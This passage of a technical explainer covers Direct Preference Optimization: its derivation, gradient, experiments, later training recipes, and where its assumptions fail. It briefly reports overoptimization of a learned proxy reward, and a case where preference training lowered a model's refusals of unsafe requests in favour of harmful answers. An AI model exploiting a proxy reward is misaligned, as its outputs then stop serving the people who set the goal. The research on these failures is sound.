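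Subtracting β log Z from any reward in the class gives an implicit reward, and the class contains only one. Suppose the implicit rewards of two policies π and π′ differ by a constant c for some prompt. Then π′(y) = π(y) exp(c/β) for every response y. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so c must be zero. In the example, the scores 0, 1, 3 and the scores 10, 11, 13 belong to the same class, and both lead to −1.28, −0.28, 1.72.

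This representative is the member of the class for which Z equals 1. A language model normalises its probabilities at every token, so Z always equals 1 for its implicit reward. DPO therefore never has to compute Z, and it can still fit any pattern of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β × average of σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) [ ∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻) ],

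where r̂ is the implicit reward. A training step moves against this gradient, which pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) sets the size of the push. It is the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong choice. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, every implicit reward is 0, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the policy orders correctly by a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, and one that it orders wrongly by the same margin has a weight of 0.95.

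The reference policy affects the gradient only through this weight. Rafailov's team also tried *unlikelihood* training, which omits the weight and simply raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On summarisation, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when".

A training step can also raise the probability of a response that was not in the comparison, as the three-response example shows. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per response and gets its probabilities by exponentiating and normalising these numbers. It starts at the reference and trains on one comparison, in which a person preferred C to A. With β = 1 and a step size of 1, the update adds 0.5 to C's number, subtracts 0.5 from A's and leaves B's unchanged. The probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.35, 0.46 and 0.19. B gains probability because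 the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of C and A.

With enough comparisons of every pair, the updates balance at the tilted distribution. Of 100 people who compare C with A, about 95 choose C, and each of their choices has a weight of 0.05. The other 5 choose A, with a weight of 0.95 each, so the updates toward C and toward A cancel.

In practice the preferred response often loses probability too, though less than the rejected one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive this in *From r to Q* from the fact that the implicit reward, averaged over the reference policy's own responses, equals −β KL(π₀ ‖ π). This average is zero at the start and negative once the policy has moved. Engineers commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before DPO begins, which makes those responses typical of the reference, so their average implicit reward has to fall.

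### The algorithm

DPO needs a dataset of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Training then goes as follows:

1. Choose the reference policy, ideally the model that wrote the responses. If that model is unavailable, fine-tune another one on the preferred responses and use the result.
2. Load two copies of the reference, and freeze one.
3. For a batch of pairs, compute the log-probability of both responses under both copies.
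4. Compute the loss, update the unfrozen copy, and repeat from step 3 with the next batch.

The loss takes a few lines of code to implement. Rafailov's team used a batch size of 64, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation), with almost no tuning.

RLHF with PPO usually keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a *value function*, which predicts the reward the policy will get from a given starting point. PPO subtracts this prediction from the actual reward to make its updates less noisy. Rafailov et al. relate the need for a value function to the term β log Z. Leaving this term out of the reward does not change the optimal policy, but it can make gradients estimated from samples very noisy. The term cancels in DPO, so the method needs neither a value function nor a separate reward model.

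DPO also removes sampling from the training loop, which may be the largest saving. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning, using 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train on them. The training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. But because DPO trains on a fixed dataset, the policy gets no feedback on the new responses it learns to write.

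### The first experiments

Rafailov's team ran three experiments in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive text in every pair, which produced 150,000 comparisons. They trained 22 models with various methods and settings, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

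DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's true scores. No policy can achieve a higher reward on those scores than their tilted distribution at the same divergence, so PPO trained on them could do worse than DPO only because it optimised poorly. Ziegler's team had measured a similar shortfall in 2019.

The second experiment used Reddit posts, human comparisons of summaries, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO did best at that temperature and much worse at higher ones, while DPO changed little. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model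 had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

GPT-4's judgments depended on the prompt. With a simple prompt, it chose longer and more repetitive summaries more often than people did, so the team added an instruction to consider conciseness. With that prompt, its judgments comparing DPO and PPO matched people's 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

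The third experiment tested single-turn dialogue, using Pythia-2.8B as the base model and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the preferred responses in the test set. It matched or exceeded a baseline that needed far more computation because it drew 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward-model score.

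This last experiment provides little evidence about PPO, because the only PPO model the team tested was a public one that did no better than the untrained Pythia. They used the 128-response baseline as a rough substitute. The original paper's evidence against PPO therefore comes from its sentiment and summarisation experiments. Later comparisons used stronger versions of PPO.

### Reading DPO token by token

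The original derivation treats a whole response as a single action, but a language model chooses one token at a time. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO again at the level of tokens. Let s be the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with a added. Let V*(s) be the *value* of s, the penalised reward that the optimal policy can expect from there on. Standard results on penalised reinforcement learning give

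β log(π*(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where π* is the optimal policy and r(s, a) is any reward for that token. When these terms are added up over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses share the prompt, so its value cancels between them just as β log Z did, and the loss is unchanged.

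The equation also lets us interpret each token's log-ratio as the amount by which the token improved the prospects of the response. Suppose that B and C in the earlier example begin with the same token and A begins with a different one. C's implicit reward of 1.72 then splits into 0.54 for the first token and 1.18 for the second. The first token earns no reward itself, but it makes C reachable. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this division of reward among tokens *credit assignment*, and DPO can learn it from judgements of whole responses.

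The team tested whether a Pythia-2.8B model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries had learned to assign credit to individual tokens. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The per-token rewards changed at the altered words and stayed similar elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but the evidence consists of a few examples.

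The derivation implies that searching for the most probable text under an optimal DPO policy is the same as searching for the text with the highest penalised reward. In a second test, keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate by 10–15%. With still more candidates, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell. This looks like overoptimization of the implicit reward, which is a proxy, as other learned rewards are.

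### Images and proteins

DPO needs the probability of each response. A language model provides it exactly, as a product of token probabilities, but most image generators do not. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many steps, have no practical formula for the probability of a finished image. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports that some earlier versions of DPO for these models replaced the log-probability with the evidence lower bound, while others used the probabilities of the individual denoising steps.

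Neither works for most of the newer generators that produce an image in one or a few steps. For these, Lee's team estimate the probabilities from samples. They draw images from the current generator and from a frozen copy, and measure how densely each set clusters around the preferred image and around the rejected one. They measure similarity with a pretrained image encoder and use the estimated densities in the ordinary DPO loss.

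In a one-dimensional test with four kinds of generator, the trained distributions came within about 0.003 nats of the tilted distribution. On two text-to-image models, FestDPO had higher win rates and human ratings than the competing preference methods. It also improved a protein structure generator. Its loss provably converges to the DPO loss as the number of samples grows. However, such density estimates need far more samples in high dimensions, so for images the experiments are better evidence than the proof. The method also reintroduces sampling during training, which is practical only because these generators are fast.

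### DPO in recent training recipes

When reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became common, some developers of open language models kept DPO and ran it before the reinforcement learning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models trained with DPO and then with rewards that a program can verify. Olmo 3 follows the same order, after supervised fine-tuning, for both its reasoning and chat models.

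According to Ettinger and colleagues, developers of most open reasoning models skip preference training because they have seen it mainly as a way to match human tastes. Ettinger's team used it to improve reasoning. For each prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one generated the rejected response. Further supervised training on the large model's responses alone lowered the average score of the team's 7-billion-parameter model from 70.3 to 64.5. From the same starting point, DPO on those responses paired with the small model's raised the score to 72.9.

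*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) summarises several analyses that split DPO's gradient into a weighted imitation term and a negative signal. In Olmo 3, imitation alone made the model worse, so the gain from DPO must have come from the contrast with worse responses. The larger model's response in each pair was always labelled as better, without anyone comparing the two. The Bradley-Terry model of human choice therefore no longer describes the data, although the loss is still the one Rafailov's team derived.

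Ettinger's team also tested whether DPO helps the reinforcement learning that follows:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| Supervised, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| Supervised, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| Supervised, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

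Running DPO before reinforcement learning raised the final average score by about two points, although each figure comes from a single evaluation run. The DPO model's outputs were less random than the supervised model's, but it was more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning had more correct solutions to reinforce. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO also raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 69.1 to 78.6, but extended reinforcement learning brought it back down to 69.1.

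Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, give a similar reason for using two DPO stages before reinforcement learning. They adapted open Qwen models for legal, tax and news work at Thomson Reuters. The first stage covers general behaviour, and the second covers single decisions within long research tasks, such as whether to search for documents before answering. In one type of preference pair, the model answers from memory in the rejected response, often with invented citations, and runs a search in the preferred one. Both stages add a supervised term for the preferred responses, and the second uses a larger β to preserve what the model learned in the first.

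The team argues that preparing pairs in advance allows better supervision. A stronger model can write the preferred response using an expert's marking scheme, and the judge can be too resource-intensive to run inside a reinforcement-learning loop. To check that DPO had not narrowed the model too much, they measured the best reward among k attempts at tasks outside the DPO data. The model did better after DPO than before it at every k they tried.

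Olmo 3 and Thomson both omit the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, so their recipes use the reference policy only in the DPO stage, where β still controls how strongly the loss keeps the trained policy close to it.

Other developers go straight from supervised training to reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one example. A program could check the answer to every training prompt, so the developers chose checkable rewards over RLHF, which would have needed a reward model whose errors might dominate training. This concern does not apply to DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

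Online DPO restores the sampling and the reward model that the original method removed. In *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), the current policy generates pairs of responses, and a reward model estimates the probability that each one is better. The loss then weights both possible orderings by these probabilities. If the reward model gives one response a 55% chance of being better, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by only 0.2. The developers report that alignment improved with no loss of reasoning ability, and that the share of responses that never end fell to 3.8%.

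Online DPO is close to the reinforcement learning that DPO was meant to replace. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* cites a proof that online DPO is equivalent to GRPO with two responses per prompt. If one response is correct and the other wrong, GRPO normalises their rewards to +1 and −1. Without a KL penalty, its update then raises the log-probability of the correct response and lowers that of the wrong one. DPO's update does the same, but scales the change by a weight that shrinks as the policy learns the pair.

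## Which assumptions of the DPO derivation fail in practice

DPO and RLHF share an objective, so in theory they produce the same policy. The proof relies on conditions that ordinary training does not meet, even when human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The policy must be able to represent any distribution, the comparisons must be representative of the responses the trained policy will generate, and training must reach the minimum of the loss. In practice, DPO also depends on its implicit reward scoring new responses about as accurately as a separate reward model would.

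### A policy that can take any form

A real network can represent only some distributions, and therefore only some implicit rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out which of these DPO picks when the true reward is not among them. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the true probability that a person prefers y to y′, and P̂(y ≻ y′) the probability that the implicit reward predicts. With unlimited data, minimising the DPO loss is the same as minimising

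Σ n(y, y′) KL( P(y ≻ y′) ‖ P̂(y ≻ y′) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares that pair. The loss on each pair equals this divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the policy. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the network can express. If the set contains the true reward, every term can reach zero and the counts are irrelevant. Otherwise the network has to accept errors on some pairs, and the counts determine which ones.

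The example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The network has a single weight θ, and its probabilities for the responses are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes y₁ more likely and y₂ less likely, and lowering it does the opposite, so the network can never make both more likely than y₃.

With β = 1, the implicit reward of y₁ exceeds that of y₃ by exactly θ. The true difference is 1. If almost all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, DPO fits them by setting θ to about 1. That choice also cuts the probability of y₂, the best response, from 0.33 to 0.09. The outcomes for β = 1 are as follows:

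| Training | θ | Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons y₁ with y₃ | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons y₁ with y₂ | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 |
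| Tilted distribution (any policy allowed) | – | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 2.58 |

In the second row, DPO leaves the policy worse than it started, even with unlimited accurate data and perfect optimisation. RLHF with the true reward cannot do this, because leaving θ at 0 earns a reward of 2 with no penalty, and the optimum must do at least as well. Real datasets usually compare any given pair only once, so the imbalance that matters is probably between kinds of comparison, such as many pairs that differ in tone and few that differ in accuracy.

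Gopalan and colleagues derived a repair, AuxDPO, by asking which errors in the reward are harmless to RLHF. When the policy stays close to the reference, a reward r affects the RLHF solution only through the average of r(y)∇log π₀(y) over the reference policy's responses. Two rewards with the same average lead to the same policy, even if they rank the responses differently. AuxDPO therefore adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, and penalises offsets that would change this average:

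L = −average of log σ( r̂(y⁺) + δ(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻) − δ(y⁻) ) + λ ‖average of δ(y)∇log π₀(y)‖².

In the example, the penalty is zero when y₁ and y₂ have equal offsets, whatever the offset of y₃. Offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 with θ = −0.5 reproduce all three sets of comparisons exactly, so AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.5 regardless of the counts. AuxDPO agrees with RLHF only in the limit of large β, where both give θ = −0.5/β. At β = 1, RLHF would move θ twice as far.

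The theory fits large models less well. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more weights than its dataset has responses, so the penalty is generally zero only if all the offsets are zero. The offsets can still help because the penalty is soft, but how much they help depends on λ.

The team tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One set of tests measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat comparisons, DPO changed accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by +14%, +14% and −8% from the base model, while AuxDPO changed it by +32%, +43% and +18%.

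A second set of tests is easier to interpret because it scores the answers that the model actually writes. These are the percentages of correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question:

| Training data | Base model | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4 | 46.6 | 52.0 |

Training with DPO on UltraFeedback made the model worse at biology, history and law, while AuxDPO improved it in every subject the team reported. AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when the team trained only the last block of the network. This supports their explanation, because a network with fewer trainable weights can represent fewer rewards.

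Training procedures such as early stopping and weight decay also restrict the policy. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that DPO and RLHF can have different optima under these restrictions. In a simulation with three responses, they added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two policies matched without the penalty and moved further apart as it grew. Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO's link to RLHF cannot fully explain why DPO often works well in practice.

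A restricted network does not always favour RLHF, because the reward model is a network as well. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared the methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
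| Policy is too weak | RLHF does at least as well | either can win |

If only the policy is too weak, RLHF still learns the right reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. If only the reward model is too weak, RLHF optimises a distorted reward, whereas DPO avoids this by fitting the policy directly. If both are too weak but can express exactly the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

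Shi and colleagues confirmed the pattern by comparing RLHF with online DPO on GPT-2-large, with a classifier of harmless text as the true reward. RLHF outperformed DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model.

They expect weak policies to be the more common problem. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a DPO policy has to assign every token a log-ratio that includes the value of the tokens that might follow. This may be why OpenAI could train a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

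### Data that cover what the policy will write

DPO computes its loss only on responses in the dataset, and the probabilities of all other responses change as a side effect. *Coverage* describes how well the data represent the responses the trained policy will produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the largest ratio π(y)/π₀(y) between a response's probability under a policy π and under the reference policy π₀, assuming the compared responses come from π₀. The paper proves that DPO is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only under *global coverage*, where one constant bounds this ratio for every policy that training might return. For online RLHF, a bound for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference is enough.

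DPO, unlike RLHF, does not sample from its own policy, so its loss does not penalize shifting probability to responses outside the dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two sensible answers about half the time, and a garbled text one time in a million. The dataset compares only the two answers, and people choose the better one 73% of the time. With β = 1, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the better answer is 2.7 times as probable as the other. Probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 satisfy this condition, but so do 0.0073 and 0.0027, with the remaining 0.99 on the garbled text.

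In RLHF, that last policy would mostly produce the garbled text, and its divergence from the reference would be about 13.6 nats, so the RLHF objective would be higher for this policy only if the text's reward were about 14 points too high. DPO lacks this protection. Song and colleagues show that a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite reverse KL divergence from the reference, even though the DPO loss is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence.

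This shows what the DPO loss permits, which may differ from what training does. A run that starts at the reference policy might never come near the garbled text, and Gopalan and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether DPO would return the policy in the formal counterexample. Good coverage is not enough either. In their own example, the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so the ratio of policy to reference probability cannot exceed 3, yet DPO still lowers the expected reward.

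Kallus (2025) argues in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that coverage is not a concern if the comparisons come from the reference policy. However, Kallus also assumes that the log-ratios of all candidate policies stay within a fixed bound, which rules out most of the policies that worry Song's team.

The KL penalty in RLHF also gives only limited protection. A policy can stay within 10 nats of the reference and still give probability 0.5 to a response that the reference produces about once in a billion attempts. If the reward model is badly wrong about that response, the penalty may not be enough. Chi-squared penalties are meant to address this problem.

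The theory agrees with several experiments that Song and colleagues cite. In 2024, Tang and colleagues repeatedly found that online methods beat offline ones, tested a range of explanations, and concluded that sampling from the current policy was essential. Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling and contrastive losses such as DPO's have separate benefits, so combining them works best.

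Song's team derived a hybrid method, HyPO, from their analysis. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed comparisons, samples new responses from the current policy, and uses them only to estimate and penalise the reverse KL divergence. The new responses need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries, it had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. It also did better than DPO on general chat benchmarks.

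### Training that reaches the minimum

With a finite dataset, reaching the minimum may not be desirable. Hu and colleagues consider the common case where each prompt has one recorded choice between two responses. If a person chose y⁺ once, the loss keeps falling as the probability of y⁻ approaches zero, whatever β is, so the exact minimum does not depend on the reference policy. Trained models stay near the reference largely because training stops early. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces this unbounded goal with a finite one.

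How far from the optimum does training stop? Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They compared it with the ranking accuracy of the exact optimum. If a share p of people prefer y⁺ to y⁻, the optimum satisfies

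π*(y⁺)/π*(y⁻) = [π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Suppose 73% of people prefer y⁺ but the reference policy makes y⁻ a hundred times as probable as y⁺. With β = 0.1, the last factor is about 22,000, so the optimal policy makes y⁺ about 220 times as probable as y⁻. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 7.4, and the optimal policy still makes y⁻ more than 13 times as probable as y⁺.

The equivalence of DPO and RLHF holds even when the RLHF optimum ranks a pair of responses wrongly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that the DPO derivation tacitly assumes that this optimum ranks every pair correctly. But the derivation substitutes a ratio of policy to reference probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula, and that step is valid whichever response the policy makes more probable, so the exact DPO optimum ranks the pair wrongly too.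 Yang and colleagues do give a reason to want a different objective when the reference policy is poor, and their method adds constraints that enforce the correct ranking.

The models that Chen and colleagues tested fell far short of the optimum. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters per pair, they compared probabilities after adjusting for response length:

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Exact optimum (median over a range of β) |
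|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% |

The figures for the optimum are probably too high, because they are calculated as if nearly everyone would agree on any pair where all the recorded raters agreed, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. The gap also appears in models trained with RLHF, so DPO is not the only cause.

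The team then trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and tracked a sample of the training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

If the reference policy favours the rejected response by c nats, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls below log(1 + exp(−βc)). The loss on every pair starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69. With β = 0.1, it must fall below 0.49 to correct a gap of 4.6 nats (a hundredfold difference in probability), and below 0.007 to correct a gap of 50 nats. Small differences per token add up over a long response, and the team found that the hardest pairs to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones.

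A model with low ranking accuracy can still write well. DPO trains the implicit reward, which compares a response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model, so a policy can learn a preference and still give the rejected response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Their result is better treated as evidence that practical training ends far from the optimum that the equivalence proof depends on.

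### Where the probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for the fall in the preferred response's probability that often accompanies DPO. The effect is harmless if the responses that gain the lost probability mean much the same as the preferred one, but the paper calls it catastrophic if they mean something very different.

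Rafailov's team had linked the fall to the usual practice of fine-tuning on the preferred responses first. Other researchers blamed limited model capacity or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues found the effect in a much simpler setting. They trained each model on one prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word answers, and averaged the results over ten prompts:

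| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, and "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", and "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The effect also appeared in models that had no fine-tuning beforehand, and in models trained with IPO.

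The explanation lies in how a language model computes probabilities. It scores each word by multiplying an internal state by a fixed-length list of numbers, called the word's *unembedding*, then turns the scores into probabilities. DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred word's unembedding minus the rejected word's. Suppose, for illustration, that each unembedding is a single number for agreement, with 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the state by −2 − (−3) = +1, which changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +2, −2 and −3. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

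Real unembeddings have thousands of numbers, and training changes both them and the state, but the same principle applies. The more similar the two responses are, the less their difference has in common with the preferred one. For longer responses, Razin's team derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. This score identified the training pairs that caused the most displacement, while simpler measures, such as how many words the responses share, did not.

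This can seriously harm safety. In one experiment, preference learning meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

Displacement can also be useful. Song and colleagues show that when a dataset contains only mediocre responses, lowering the probability of both responses in a pair can be the right result, because a network that generalises well may move that probability to better responses outside the dataset. Without such generalisation, DPO can raise the probability of poor responses. A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore a reason to inspect the model's outputs, but does not by itself show that training has failed.

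### An implicit reward that generalises

Rafailov's team proved that implicit rewards can represent any pattern of Bradley-Terry preferences, but several tests suggest that DPO is worse than reward-model training at learning such a reward from limited data. Shi and colleagues trained the same GPT-2-large model both as a reward model and with DPO, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about safety and quality. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model predicted preferences better than the implicit reward did. They also cite later experiments by Razin's group on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with the same result. According to Yang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that the implicit reward generalises much worse than a reward model to unfamiliar kinds of data.

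Shi's team give a statistical reason. Suppose the true reward depends on only k of the d features that the model computes from a text. With n comparisons, a reward model designed to exploit this has a squared error of roughly k log(d)/n. DPO's error is at least roughly d/n, because its log-ratios also depend on how the reference policy would continue the text, which can involve all d features even if the reward does not.

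The size of this advantage in practice is uncertain. Shi's team cite a reward model in which 4.2–7.5% of the features mattered. With 4,096 features and 5% relevant, the two formulas differ by a factor of only 2.4, ignoring constants. Their proof covers two-token responses and uses an estimator, designed for sparse rewards, that ordinary reward-model training does not use.

The implicit reward can also be overoptimized. When Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia-2.8B during DPO training, its win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. As the model moved further from the reference, it kept getting better at ranking the dataset's responses, but the win rate of its own responses fell. The loss on held-out comparisons was still falling at that point, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the decline, and engineers who choose a checkpoint by validation loss alone could miss it.

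### DPO compared with PPO

RLHF learns human preferences from the same comparisons as DPO, and sampling new responses from the policy adds no human judgements, so it is not obvious why RLHF's two stages should ever do better than DPO's one. Swamy and colleagues offer an explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). For many tasks, recognising a good response is easier than writing one, so a reward model can be a simpler function than a policy and easier to learn from limited data. RLHF's second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Shi and colleagues adopt this explanation for the case of a weak policy.

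On this account, RLHF should outperform DPO when its reward model is good, and some large experiments support this. Shi and colleagues cite two studies. Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiments on safety and programming favoured RLHF with a perfect reward signal, and Ivison and colleagues found that PPO with a good reward model could beat DPO.

Shi's team also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. That cannot be the full explanation, because DPO also outperformed PPO when PPO had the true scores. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that Xu's team found PPO superior only with careful tuning, and that PPO costs four to eight times as much as DPO.

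The choice of algorithm may matter less than the data. According to the same survey, Ivison's team gained 8% from better preference data and 2.5% from replacing DPO with PPO. The differences in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) are also small. It scores models on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to role-play:

| Model | Base | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
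| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 |

In each model, one of the two methods did worse than no training. DPO is still more convenient for smaller projects. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which develops a language model for statistics, first tried GRPO, found it unstable and complex, and switched to DPO.

### Repairs

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO, and most of them address only one of its faults.

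| Repair | Fault it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AuxDPO | The network cannot express the true reward | Exact only near the reference policy |
| HyPO | The policy drifts to responses outside the data | Requires sampling during training |
| DPO-Positive and other added supervised terms | The preferred response loses probability | Tie the policy to the quality of the preferred responses |
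| Filtering out similar pairs | Probability moves to responses with a different meaning | Discards data |
| Online DPO | The data do not represent the current policy | Requires sampling and new labels |

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a loss term to keep the preferred response probable. In the exam tests by Gopalan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.6% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO-Positive, compared with 27.1% with DPO. AuxDPO scored higher than both.

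A supervised term is a less precise remedy for the loss of refusals because it raises the probability of every preferred response, including those in pairs that cause no harm. Razin and colleagues instead removed the pairs with the highest similarity scores, which prevented the drop in refusals more effectively. Removing pairs suits datasets in which a minority of pairs cause the harmful displacement.

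Online DPO improves coverage because the comparisons follow the policy as it changes. Shi and colleagues prove that, with a suitable way of choosing which responses to compare, its gradient also approximates that of the RLHF objective. The approximation gets worse as differences in reward grow, and in their experiments RLHF clearly outperformed online DPO when they multiplied the true reward by 4. New comparisons do not make the network more expressive. Shi's team construct a case with a weak policy in which online DPO falls short by exactly as much as ordinary DPO, and they cite an experiment by Swamy's team on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model in which online training improved DPO very little.

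## Identity preference optimization and methods that need no reward score

When each pair of responses has only one recorded choice, the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), Azar, Rowland and colleagues traced this fault to the quantity that DPO and RLHF both maximise. They chose a different quantity and derived the identity preference optimization (IPO) loss from it, much as Rafailov's team had derived DPO.

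### A general objective

Azar and colleagues wrote the objective in terms of preference probabilities instead of rewards:

J(π) = E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y is sampled from the policy and y′ from μ, the fixed distribution that produced the dataset's responses. Ψ (psi) is any non-decreasing function. For a given response y, averaging Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) over y′ gives a number, g(y), which replaces the reward. The optimum is therefore another tilted distribution, proportional to π₀(y) exp(g(y)/β).

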